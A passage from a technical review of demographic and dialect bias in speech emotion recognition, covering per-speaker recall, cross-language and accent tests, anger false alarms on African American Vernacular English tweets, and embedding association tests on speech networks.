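An average over new speakers can hide people for whom the system hardly works. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested one EMO-DB actor at a time, the recurrent network's accuracy averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. In *A Transfer Learning Method for Speech Emotion Recognition from Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), recall averaged over the emotions ranged from 65% to 79% across the five IEMOCAP sessions.

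In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on top of Whisper, a speech-recognition network. Its average recall for six emotions was 68% over the whole test set of MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech. But when the team calculated recall separately for each speaker, only 39% of speakers were above 50%, and 5% were above 75%. When a correct second-ranked prediction also counted, 23% of speakers were above 75%.

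Some of this variation may be an artefact. A speaker with one sad clip has a recall for sadness of either 0% or 100%, and Mitra and colleagues don't explain how they scored speakers who had no clips of an emotion. Their gender comparison is even less reliable. In a separate set of conversations, 7% of women and 14% of men were above 75%, which the team calls a significant effect of gender. Those percentages match 2 of 28 women and 8 of 58 men, a difference chance could easily produce. For the podcasts, 46% of women and 50% of men were above 50%. Both shares exceed the overall share of 39%, so these figures can't all describe the same speakers.

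Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured inequality between speakers with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>| / (2N²ū)

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the average recall for speaker i, ū is its mean over speakers and N is the number of speakers. The coefficient is 0 if the system works equally well for every speaker. It averaged 0.33 across their models trained on MSP-Podcast. If the mean recall were 50%, two speakers picked at random would differ by about 33 points on average. More accurate models tended to be more equal, with a correlation of −0.34. Improving a system may therefore help the people it serves worst, even without training methods designed to even out results.

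The coefficient was only 0.08 for a corpus of German children's speech, but that corpus has two categories. Guessing therefore gives every speaker a recall of about 50%, which leaves less room for inequality, so the low coefficient doesn't mean the children's voices were easier to treat equally.

### Which wrong labels appear

More clips are ambiguous when the voice is unfamiliar. Base rates then have more influence, so one would expect systems to fall back on the most common emotion. The confusion matrices, which count how often each emotion receives each label, mostly show this pattern.

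In *A Transfer Learning Method*, neutral was the most common wrong label for every other emotion in IEMOCAP, and the model gave it to 28% of the excited clips. The paper attributes this to the many moments without emotion in even an emotional clip. The model of Mitra and colleagues labelled most sad clips neutral, with sadness as its second choice. *Dual-branch Graph Domain Adaptation for Cross-scenario Multi-modal Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that its model labelled many sad and angry clips happy or neutral, and attributes this to the small number of sad and angry training examples. That model doesn't rely on sound alone, so its errors are weaker evidence about recognising emotion from the voice.

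Neutral is also the most common label in MSP-Podcast, so it is hard to tell whether a model favours neutral itself or whichever label is most common. Mitra and colleagues' model tended to label surprised clips as happy, and its training data contained more happy clips than surprised ones. This suggests that a system picks the most common emotion among those that sound similar, rather than always defaulting to neutral.

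*Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested a model on RAVDESS after training it on other recordings. The model classified 47% of the clips correctly. It tended to confuse anger with happiness and neutral speech with sadness, so it was better at detecting how agitated the actors were than whether they were pleased. The paper recommends the model for its sensitivity to anger, but a model can achieve high sensitivity by labelling too many clips as angry.

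These confusion matrices pool all the speakers, so they can't show whether calm people with loud or high voices get labelled angry. A researcher would have to count the false "anger" labels on each person's neutral clips and compare that count with the person's usual pitch and loudness.

### New recordings and new corpora

A cross-corpus test trains a system on one corpus and tests it on another. Results range from near chance to better than those within the training corpus. Dair and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on English, German and Italian acted speech in turn. Accuracy was 70% to 78% within a corpus and 15% to 26% on the other two, where guessing among six or seven emotions would give about 15%. They don't mention separating speakers in the within-corpus tests, so part of the drop may come from testing on unfamiliar voices.

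Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found the opposite after training 43 models on MSP-Podcast. Their best model had an average recall of 61% on new podcast speakers, 81% on the German actors of EmoDB and 62% on IEMOCAP. A HuBERT model scored 57%, 76% and 54%. The team argues that actors express emotions in a very typical way, which makes them easier to classify than podcast guests.

Both studies trained models on English speech and tested them on the same German corpus. The network trained on 24 actors scored 20%, and the best model trained on podcasts scored 81%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the podcast models had only four emotions to choose from and the best had been pre-trained on far more speech. Still, a change of language clearly doesn't have to make a model inaccurate. Training on many people in varied recordings is one plausible reason for the better result.

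*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) compared training on Thai speech with training on IEMOCAP, testing both on recordings of German and Italian actors. The Thai corpus gave better results even after the researchers cut both corpora to equal numbers of speakers and hours, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference. They suggest that the emotion in their scripted recordings was more consistent.

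In all of these comparisons, the speakers, microphones, acting style and labelling rules change together. Testing on new speakers within one corpus isolates the effect of the speaker fairly well, because the studio and the instructions stay the same. Derington and colleagues isolate the effect of the microphone with a Singaporean corpus of speech recorded simultaneously through a headset, a boundary microphone and a mobile phone. A model passes their test if at least 80% of its predictions stay the same when the device changes. None of these studies includes a comparable test for acting style or labelling rules.

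The robustness tests cover recording devices, noise, room acoustics and poor telephone lines. The eleven models passed between 26% and 69% of them. When the team added a cough or sneeze to podcast clips, the predictions shifted towards happiness, possibly because the models confused the sound with laughter. The speaker and the words had not changed, so a system can overgeneralise from a sound unrelated to how someone talks.

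### New languages

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, came closer than most to changing only the language. They used MSP-Podcast and the Taiwanese Mandarin corpus BIIC-Podcast, whose developers followed the same labelling procedure. They trained WavLM on 104 hours of English, then continued training it on between 1 and 20 hours of Mandarin. For comparison, they trained other copies on up to 102 hours of labelled Mandarin alone. The table shows the CCC, a measure of agreement, on Mandarin test clips.

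| Scale | About 100 hours of Mandarin | English, then some Mandarin | Mandarin hours added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 |

For arousal, training on English replaced about 90 hours of labelled Mandarin speech. Even with no Mandarin training, the English model scored at most about 0.1 lower on the development clips than the model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. Excitement seems to sound similar enough in the two languages that most of what the network learns from English applies to Mandarin.

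Predicting valence took more Mandarin training data, but the 100-hour model also predicted it poorly, so the result doesn't show that pleasantness sounds different in Mandarin. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that WavLM's mostly English pre-training is the cause, which is plausible because valence depends heavily on words. The dominance scores are too low to be useful. The 100-hour model's CCC for dominance fell from 0.307 on the development clips to 0.087 on the test clips, and Halmai and Gosztolya's only explanation is a possible error in the labels.

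*MERaLiON-SER* (MERaLiON Team, 2025) presents a system for English and Southeast Asian languages. On Singaporean English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, its average recall was 60% for seven emotions and 70% for four, using segments of up to 15 seconds. The best competing open speech model, a version of emotion2vec, scored 2 and 4 points lower, respectively. On public corpora, MERaLiON-SER scored 64% to 70% for English and about 57% to 60% for Chinese and Indonesian.

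MERaLiON-SER's results are good evidence that one system can cover several languages, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, because the training data included all four Singaporean languages and Indonesian is closely related to Malay. The MERaLiON Team had people label about 120 hours of Singaporean television, mainly in English and Mandarin. For Malay and Tamil, it used labels from emotion2vec, keeping an emotion if two versions of that model agreed and otherwise labelling the segment neutral. If both versions mistook an ordinary Tamil tone for anger, MERaLiON-SER would have been trained to make the same mistake.

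Three native speakers of each language corrected the labels of the test clips, so the test data are more trustworthy than the training data. But emotion2vec helped choose those clips, so emotions it tends to miss are probably under-represented. This could make both emotion2vec and the system trained on its labels look better than they are in comparisons with general models such as GPT-4o.

Derington and colleagues' narrower language test compares a model's predictions for each of six languages with its predictions for all six combined. The clips, in German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Mandarin, come from Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and have no emotion labels. The test can therefore show that a model labels German speakers sad unusually often, but not whether it recognises sadness in German. Because the combined set includes the language being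 tested, the 10-point limit allows that language to differ from the other five by up to 12 points.

The data2vec model, pre-trained on 1,000 hours of English, failed this test most often. However, a HuBERT model pre-trained on the same amount of English passed 96% of all fairness tests, about as many as the models pre-trained on 23 and 128 languages. The 128-language model, XLS-R, also had a CCC for valence of only 0.30 on English speech, against 0.50 for a similar network pre-trained on 63,000 hours of English. Adding languages to pre-training did not reliably make these models fairer, and it may have made them worse at capturing the meaning of English words.

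None of these studies varies the number of speakers, hours and languages separately, so they don't show which helps most. The best-measured gain comes from adding a few hours of labelled speech in the target language to a system already trained on a large corpus in another language. More speakers plausibly help too, but the evidence is indirect because the corpora with many speakers also have more hours and more varied recordings. A researcher could test this by training one system on 50 hours from 50 people and another on 50 hours from 1,000 people, with the same mix of emotions in each.

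## Tests across accents and dialects

Everyone has an accent, which is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect also has its own words and grammar. SER systems rely on features such as pitch range, rhythm, loudness and voice quality, which change with emotion but also differ between accents. A system trained mostly on one variety of English may therefore mistake the ordinary sound of another for a mood.

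People in Belfast usually end a plain statement on a rising pitch, while people in southern England usually end it on a falling one. A southerner whose voice rises at the end of "the bus is late" may well be surprised or doubtful. A system that learnt from southern voices to link a final rise with surprise would label many ordinary Belfast statements as surprised.

A cue such as average pitch or loudness is roughly a sum of three parts:

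x = s + a + e

Here s is the speaker's own voice, a is the effect of the accent and e is the effect of the emotion. A single clip gives the system only x. If an accent adds 15 hertz and mild anger also adds 15 hertz, calm speech with the accent and mildly angry speech without it have the same pitch. Developers can remove s and a together by subtracting a person's average over many clips, but they need earlier recordings of that person. The subtraction also leaves the shape of the melody unchanged, so the Belfast rise would remain.

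### Thirty-one accents reading one paragraph

In their accent test, Derington and colleagues apply demographic parity to the Speech Accent Archive, which holds more than 2,000 recordings of people reading the same English paragraph. According to *Method Tests*, a web page from audEERING, the company where most of the team worked, each accent is named after the speakers' native language. The test has 31 accent groups, including one of native English speakers. Each group has five women and five men, who together supply at least 60 clips.

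This way of naming accents means the test covers foreign accents but not dialects, since a Glaswegian and a Texan would both count as "English". It also mixes accent with fluency. If one group received more "sad" labels, it could be because its members read slowly and carefully in a second language, and some of them may really have been nervous.

The amount of speech is also small. The paper puts a typical reading at just over three minutes, but the archive's passage is a 69-word shopping request that takes about half a minute to read aloud, so ten readings would come to about five minutes of speech per accent.

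The test compares each accent with all the recordings combined.

| Output | What the test compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, happiness, neutral, sadness | Share of clips with each label | Within 22.5 percentage points |
| Arousal, valence, dominance (0 to 1) | Mean score | Within 0.075 |
| Arousal, valence, dominance (0 to 1) | Share of clips in each quarter of the scale | Within 22.5 percentage points |

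The team set the limit of 22.5 points by simulating random models, and it is especially loose for rare labels. If a real system labelled 5% of all the readings angry, the standard error for 60 clips would be about 3 points, but an accent would still pass if 27% of its clips were labelled angry.

The limit for the mean, 0.075, has a similar weakness. The simulated scores have a standard deviation of one sixth of the scale, while a real model's scores for one calm paragraph probably vary less. On the seven-point scale that raters use, 0.075 is almost half a point. A model could raise the arousal score of every clip in one accent from 0.35 to 0.42 and pass both tests, because the mean moves by only 0.07 and all the clips stay in the same quarter of the scale.

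The paper's discussion doesn't say which accents any model failed on, or whether the failures made speakers seem angrier, sadder or calmer. It charts accent results only as an average over the models, for the three scales, and leaves the details to the companion website. The overall fairness scores do set some limits, however. Each is the average of five pass rates, for accent, language, the sentiment of the words, pitch and sex. If F is that average and A is the pass rate for accent, then even with perfect results on the other four,

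A ≥ 5F − 4

For the four emotion labels, CNN14, a network with no pre-training, passed 98.8% of the fairness tests overall, so it must have passed at least 94% of those on accent. WavLM, the model with the best average performance, passed 90.2% overall, so its pass rate on accent could be anywhere from 51% to 100%. The overall pass rates therefore don't show whether WavLM has a problem with accents.

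One model, axlstm, passed every accent check for valence, but this is the model whose valence predictions hardly follow the labels.

An earlier version of the paper reports that, in the separate test of languages, the wav2vec 2.0 models tended to score English lower and Italian higher on all three scales, and the HuBERT models also tended to score Italian higher. The volunteers read different sentences and used different equipment, so the higher scores may not be due to how Italian sounds, although they fit the popular idea that it is an expressive language.

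Like the language test, the accent test can detect only false alarms, however strict its limits are. Checking whether a system misses real anger in some accents requires emotional speech with an accent label on every clip.

### The shortage of suitable recordings

Very few corpora have both emotion and accent labels. The race and ethnicity labels in CREMA-D cannot replace accent labels, because neither reliably indicates how someone speaks. CREMA-D also uses fixed sentences, so its recordings cannot show differences in grammar between dialects. Derington and colleagues found no readily available test set labelled for several attributes at once, such as accent and language, so they could not test combinations of attributes.

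There is little evidence about particular varieties of English. The MERaLiON Team's score covers Singaporean English as a whole, so it can't show whether results are worse for people with stronger local accents. Weissler and Boland's experiment on African American English tested human listeners, not software.

Aslan (2025) comes close to a useful design by having the same people speak two languages. Twelve teenagers and twelve adults aged 55 or over performed four emotions in Danish and English while an SER system scored them live. Each emotion was a target on a chart of valence and arousal, and participants tried to hit it with their voices. Contrary to expectations, Aslan found no significant differences.

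This is weak evidence that age and language don't matter. With twelve people in each age group, a difference has to be about 0.85 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. Some participants recorded themselves, and not everyone did the task the same way. The comparison between languages is more sensitive because it compares each person with themselves, but the words change along with the pronunciation.

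A better test of accent would use people fluent in two varieties of the same language. Each would act the same sentence, with the same emotion and the same microphone, in both varieties. Any change in the predicted emotion label would then have to come from the accent or from a difference in the acting. Listeners who know both varieties could check the acting.

### African American Vernacular English in tweets

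The most detailed evidence about a dialect comes from text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested emotion classifiers on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They collected 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links.

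The team scored each tweet for dialect density. A program looked for 15 features, such as "she a nurse" without "is", "done" for a completed action, and particular slang words. It scaled each feature f from 0 to 1 and took the average:

Density = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>15</sub>) / 15

Tweets from neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). The team counted a density of 0.07 or more as high. One fully present feature gives a density of 0.067, so a tweet can count as high with little more than one clear feature.

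Annotators then labelled 875 tweets, about half of them high in density, for seven emotions. The paper gives the number of annotators as twelve in most passages and eleven in one. Three of them were African Americans fluent in AAVE, and only they decided the labels for the high-density tweets. All the annotators could contribute to the labels for the rest, which represent General American English.

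The next table gives the results for the four best classifiers. SpanEmo and RoBERTa GoEmotions are specialised emotion models, and Latimer is a version of GPT with extra training on community texts such as oral histories. A ratio of 2 means an error is twice as common in high-density tweets.

| Classifier | False alarms for anger, all tweets | Ratio for false anger | Ratio for missed joy |
|---|---|---|---|
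| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 | Not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 | 3.5 |

SpanEmo's false alarm rate for anger was 25% on low-density tweets and 60% on high-density ones. Its overall rate of 37% implies that about two thirds of the tweets without an anger label were low-density. Assuming the same proportions, GPT-4o-mini's rate would be about 7% on low-density tweets and about 21% on high-density ones. Both differences are too large to plausibly result from sampling error.

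SpanEmo's 60% is partly due to a very low threshold, since the team counted an emotion as present if the model scored it at just 0.05. A company using a higher threshold would get fewer false alarms. But the threshold doesn't explain the disparity, because GPT-4o-mini returned its labels directly and had an even higher ratio.

AAVE speakers labelled more of every emotion than the other annotators did, except for disgust in high-density tweets, so the disparity does not seem to come from a reluctance to call tweets angry either. Such reluctance would have made more of the classifiers' "anger" predictions count as false alarms.

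Profanity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two of the 15 dialect features are the n-word and the use of "ass" in phrases such as "some random-ass bar". High-density tweets are therefore more likely to contain profanity, and a classifier that labels all profanity as anger would make more mistakes on them. These mistakes would still be unfair to people who use the words affectionately or for emphasis, but they would not show that the dialect's grammar affects the classifier.

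To find out which features mattered, the team used them to predict each annotator's and each model's labels with linear regression, then averaged the sizes of the statistically significant coefficients across emotions. For the three AAVE speakers, the strongest feature was "done" for a completed action, at 0.29, while the n-word was at 0.17. For the other annotators, the n-word was strongest, at 0.29. The models depended most on "ass", at 0.24, followed by the n-word at 0.20 and missing verb endings at 0.19. Since verb endings are grammatical, profanity may not be the whole explanation. But the average leaves out coefficients that weren't significant, which makes a feature with mixed effects look more important than it is.

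The high-density tweets also seem to contain more real anger. They make up nearly half the sample but only about a third of the tweets without an anger label, according to the estimate above. Some of the high-density tweets without that label may have been borderline cases, which are hard for any classifier to label. A fairer comparison would match tweets for swearing and for how clearly the annotators judged them not to be angry.

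Only two annotators labelled about three quarters of the high-density tweets, and only one labelled the rest. The three AAVE speakers agreed well about anger, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between pairs of raters) of 0.71, against 0.50 among the other annotators. This makes the anger results more trustworthy than those for vaguer emotions. Three people can't represent all AAVE speakers, and the team acknowledges this by calling the labels "silver" rather than "gold".

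Across neighbourhoods, the models' predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (median correlation 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). These tweets have no human labels, so the correlations can't separate biased predictions from real differences in what people wrote, but the results from the labelled sample make bias a likely part of the explanation. If a city used such a model to map public anger, the map could therefore partly reflect differences in dialect.

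### From a dialect to a wrong label through a transcript

Dorn and colleagues tested no speech. Their result could still matter for speech systems that turn a recording into text before judging its emotion. The error would arise in four steps:

1. An AAVE speaker makes a calm remark that contains a dialect feature.
2. A speech recogniser writes it down with that feature intact.
3. A text classifier links the feature to anger and gives the remark a high anger score.
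4. The system reports this score, or combines it with a score for tone of voice that is too weak to correct it.

Better transcription would not prevent this error and could make it more common. Let k be the share of calm dialect remarks whose features survive transcription. If speech behaved like the tweets, and remarks that lost their dialect features became like the low-density ones, SpanEmo's false alarm rate for anger would be

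k × 60% + (1 − k) × 25%

With k at 0.8, the false-alarm rate is 53%. If the recogniser rewrote most of the speech in standard grammar and k fell to 0.2, the rate would be 32%, but the transcript would be less faithful to what people said.

Transcription errors can also create a wrong emotion label in a completely different way, by changing the meaning. Researchers measure them with the word error rate:

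WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), the word error rates of two widely used recognisers, Whisper and Seamless-M4T, varied greatly across 26 groups of people speaking English as a second language. Extra training aimed at fairness reduced the average error rate across the groups by nearly 59% relative to each original model, so much of the problem seems to be fixable.

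Word error rate is a poor guide to how much transcription errors affect emotion recognition. Many learners of English pronounce "can" with a full vowel, which makes it easy to confuse with "can't". If a recogniser turns "I can help you" into "I can't help you", it gets one word in four wrong and changes a friendly offer into a refusal. Replacing "the" with "a" might count as an equally large error without affecting the emotion. Two accents with the same word error rate could therefore have very different rates of wrong emotion labels.

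A high word error rate doesn't necessarily make a group seem angrier. Random transcription errors might remove angry words as often as they add them, or produce nonsense that a classifier labels neutral. Errors lead to a stereotyped label only if they tend to add angry words or if the classifier treats garbled text as negative.

Systems that never produce a transcript may have the same problem, since Wagner and colleagues found that self-supervised speech models learn about words anyway. Such models can also contain associations between accents and pleasantness. But the tweets don't show how large an effect would be in speech. Twitter users choose spellings and emojis that have no direct equivalent in speech, and a speaker's friendly tone may correct a misleading word. The classifiers were also small or inexpensive models from early 2025 or before, so their error rates may not apply to the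 much stronger language models of late 2026.

A direct test would use recordings of AAVE speakers, with emotions labelled by people who speak the dialect. The emotion system would process each recording with a careful human transcript, then with the speech recogniser's transcript, and finally with a version rewritten in General American English. If the system wrongly detected anger more often with the human transcript than with the rewritten version, that would point to the dialect's words and grammar. If it did so more often with the recogniser's transcript than with the human one, that would point to transcription errors. Running the system on the audio alone would show whether tone of voice reduces these errors or adds others.

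## Experiments on model representations and altered voices

A gap in benchmark results between women and men may come from differences in their words, acting or microphones rather than their voices. Researchers can avoid some of these confounds by testing whether a pre-trained network represents a group's ordinary speech as similar to pleasant or unpleasant speech. They can also alter a speaker's voice without changing the words and check whether the predicted emotion changes.

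### The Speech Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how readily people link a group with pleasant or unpleasant things. Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) adapted this test to speech networks in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, calling their version the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT). SpEAT works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a clip, so it needs no emotion classifier.

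The researcher collects four sets of clips. X and Y come from two groups of speakers, such as women and men reading the same neutral paragraph. A and B contain acted speech that listeners rated as pleasant and unpleasant. The network produces a vector for every time step in every layer. The researcher averages these over time and adds up the layers, which leaves one vector per clip. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Each speaker's clip w gets a score:

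s(w) = mean<sub>a∈A</sub> cos(w, a) − mean<sub>b∈B</sub> cos(w, b)

A positive score means that the clip is nearer to pleasant speech. The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (mean<sub>X</sub> s − mean<sub>Y</sub> s) / SD<sub>X∪Y</sub> s

Here is an invented case with two clips per group.

| Clip | Average similarity to pleasant speech | Average similarity to unpleasant speech | s |
|---|---|---|---|
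| Woman 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Man 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Man 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.02 |

The women average 0.08 and the men 0. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.052, so d is about 1.5. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large, yet the similarities differ by only a few hundredths. A high d means the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation among clips, but the groups may still be close in absolute terms. With groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2, because the difference between the groups also adds to the standard deviation.

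### Which groups came out nearer to pleasant speech

Slaughter and colleagues took their pleasant and unpleasant clips from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set, in which six white American actors aged 19 to 21 read neutral sentences in happy, sad, angry and calm tones. They used each actor's ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated clips. Because the same six voices appear in both the pleasant and unpleasant sets, sounding young and white is not enough to produce a high score.

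The team tested 16 networks from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families, with about 60 clips per group of speakers.

| Comparison | Speech | Networks with the first group nearer to pleasant speech |
|---|---|---|
| US accent, foreign accent | Read paragraph | 15 of 16 |
| Young, old | Read paragraph | 15 of 16 |
| Women, men | Read paragraph | 14 of 16 |
| European American, African American | Interviews | 14 of 16 |
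| Not disabled, disabled | Read phrases | 14 of 16 |
| Human, synthetic | Read paragraph | 6 of 16 |

These counts add up to 78, but the paper gives the total as 79 of 96. In every comparison, people taking the Implicit Association Test had also favoured the first group.

The speakers compared by accent, age and gender all read the same paragraph, so their words can't explain those results. The interviews are less tightly controlled, so the team ran the transcripts through five sentiment tools. Only one of the 16 scores differed significantly by race, and it was more positive for the group that the networks tended to disfavour.

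The test's unpleasant clips can be sad or angry, so the result for African American speakers doesn't show that the networks associate them with anger in particular. A score also doesn't indicate its cause. If older people read more slowly and the sad actors also spoke slowly, the older readers' clips would come out nearer to unpleasant speech. Emotional overgeneralisation could begin this way even if nobody in the training data had expressed a prejudice.

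### Whether the association reaches the predicted emotion

Slaughter and colleagues then used all 1,800 Morgan clips to train classifiers on top of each network to predict valence, and ran them on the speaker groups' clips. In 66 of the 96 tests (69%), the group whose speech was closer to pleasant speech in the network's representations also received the higher average predicted valence.

The 66 matches in 96 tests are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent. All 16 networks processed the same six pairs of speaker groups, and many of the networks are closely related. If each test were an independent coin toss, one would expect 48 matches, with a standard deviation of √(96 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.9. The actual count would then be 3.7 standard deviations above the expected one, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if the results of any two networks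 on the same comparison have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 15ρ). With ρ at 0.2, it doubles to 9.8, and 66 matches are 1.8 standard deviations above 48, short of the usual standard for significance.

Half is also too low a bar. The networks favoured the first group in 82% of tests. Suppose the classifiers did so in 70%, for reasons unrelated to the particular network underneath. They would still agree in

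0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 63%

of tests, or about 60 of the 96. The figure of 66 is therefore weak evidence that a network with a stronger association produces a more biased classifier. The Morgan actors also supplied both the reference clips for SpEAT and the training data for the classifiers, which makes agreement more likely than it would be with a separate emotion corpus.

The averages are more informative. In every comparison except human against synthetic speech, the classifiers gave higher average valence to the group that the networks placed, on average, nearer to pleasant speech. For example, readers with a foreign accent tended to get lower valence than Americans reading the same paragraph. This is a real disparity in the output, though the classifiers were trained on emotional speech from only six people.

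### Why *Emo-bias* found almost no link

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues calculated SpEAT scores for gender in 15 networks and got values from 0.29 to 1.77. They then checked whether networks with higher scores also had larger gender gaps in F1 for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The table gives the correlations for two choices of reference clips.

| Corpus used to train the classifier | Morgan clips | NNIME clips |
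|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | 0.06 | −0.45 |
| CREMA-D | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| MSP-IMPROV | −0.56 | 0.02 |
| NNIME | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| MSP-Podcast | 0.44 | −0.43 |

With 15 networks, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.51 or below about −0.51. Only two in the table are significant, and they have opposite signs. The correlations also depend heavily on the choice of reference clips. For MSP-Podcast, switching from the English Morgan clips to the Mandarin NNIME clips changed the correlation from 0.44 to −0.43. The F1 gaps were the same in both calculations, so the ranking of the networks by SpEAT must have changed.

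Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in a network's representation hardly carries over to emotion classification, which they say contradicts Slaughter and colleagues. They suggest that the results differ because Slaughter and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1,800 clips, rather than at least 4,000, and compared only the directions of the biases, not their sizes.

The two teams' findings can both be right because one measured average predicted valence and the other measured F1. In the earlier example of a system with a lower threshold for happiness in women, F1 was almost the same for both genders when the test set had equal numbers of happy and neutral clips. Yet that system would label about 63% of the women's clips happy and only 50% of the men's. A SpEAT score might well predict that difference without predicting F1.

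### How much of the association the networks learn

A network could get a high score simply because women's voices share some acoustic property with the pleasant clips. To check for this, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, ran SpEAT on plain acoustic features as well as on networks. Positive values mean that women, younger people or Americans were closer to pleasant speech. All the networks in the table were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

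| Representation | Women, men | Young, old | US, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 0.03 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 3 wide layers | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 narrow layers | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| wav2vec 2.0, standard | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| HuBERT, standard | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Part of a SpEAT score comes from the sound itself and the way a network processes it. Cepstral coefficients, which involve no learning, already have a medium-sized gender score of 0.50. MelHuBERT, a simplified version of HuBERT, had higher scores than the other networks even before training, when its weights were random. It is still reasonable to conclude that networks amplify these associations, because they mostly have higher scores than the acoustic features and their scores tended to rise during training.

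The two small versions of wav2vec 2.0 were trained on the same data and have almost the same number of weights, but their gender scores are 0.07 and 0.85, so a stereotype in the audiobooks can't explain the difference by itself. The team did not train emotion classifiers on these networks, so the study doesn't show whether a classifier built on the version scoring 0.07 would treat women and men more alike.

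A newer measure has a similar weakness. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) examined ten networks using synthetic speech, with 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten speaking styles. They measured "leakage", the overlap between the directions in which embeddings vary with the words and those in which they vary with the voice. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for the speech recogniser Parakeet. Leakage correlated at 0.93 with how much simple linear readouts of the embeddings differed between groups. However, the paper's theorem already ties that difference to leakage under simplifying assumptions, so the correlation mostly confirms that the assumptions fit.

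The gap between women and men in how well a network separates speaking styles is the more relevant figure for emotion. The correlation between this gap and leakage, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.4, which is not significant for ten networks. Emotion2vec, the only one of the ten built for emotion, had the largest gap and one of the lowest leakage values.

### Synthesising the same sentence in many voices

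Altering the voice tests the output directly. For a clip x and an altered version x′, the change in a system's output f is roughly

f(x′) − f(x) = effect of the apparent group + effect of artefacts + effect of altered emotional cues

Only the first term is bias, and Lin and colleagues explain in their survey of speech fairness why it is hard to isolate. Words, identity, accent and emotion share the same stretch of sound, so nobody can remove one without affecting the others.

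In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 Americans and made each voice speak the same 20 prompts in four ways: ordinary, breathy, creaky, and turning creaky towards the end. A wav2vec 2.0 emotion classifier then labelled the clips. Breathy voice made "calm" and "neutral" more likely and "fearful" and "surprised" less likely. Creaky voice made "fearful" and "happy" less likely.

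Women's voices made "fearful" and "surprised" more likely, with regression coefficients of 3.89 and 2.40. If these are log-odds, as is normal for this type of regression, a woman's voice multiplied the odds of "fearful" relative to the baseline emotion by about 49. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 600, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. The published results include no effect for anger, possibly because anger was the baseline.

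Unlike the results for breathy and creaky speech, which compare each voice with itself, the gender result compares different people. It could therefore partly reflect how these particular women and men sounded in the 12-second recordings that the software cloned. The result still fits overgeneralisation from pitch, since the words were identical and women's voices are usually higher.

Shamsaie and Modarressi also tested two commercial audio language models on their synthetic grid, using four of the ten styles. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 identified the style correctly for 71.4% of clips in female voices and 65.2% in male voices. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 73.0% and 67.9%. To account for random variation, they synthesised some clips again with identical settings and subtracted the difference this made. Changing the voice still altered the models' replies about a fifth as much as changing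 the sentence did.

However, a single Google synthesiser produced all the voices. If it expresses cheerfulness or anger more vividly in female voices, any accurate model will do better on them. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that a quirk of Google's technology is less likely to be the sole cause because OpenAI's model shows gaps too. But both models received the same clips, so more expressive female voices could still explain the gaps in both. Listeners checked 8% of the clips, and comparing their accuracy on female and male voices would help to show whether the female voices were more expressive.

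Results from synthetic voices sometimes hold up with more realistic ones. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) repeated its tests of audio language models using cloned voices of three real speakers, with American, British and Indian accents, and found closely matching patterns. The models' task was answering questions, though, and a clone good enough for that may still distort emotion.

### Shifting the pitch

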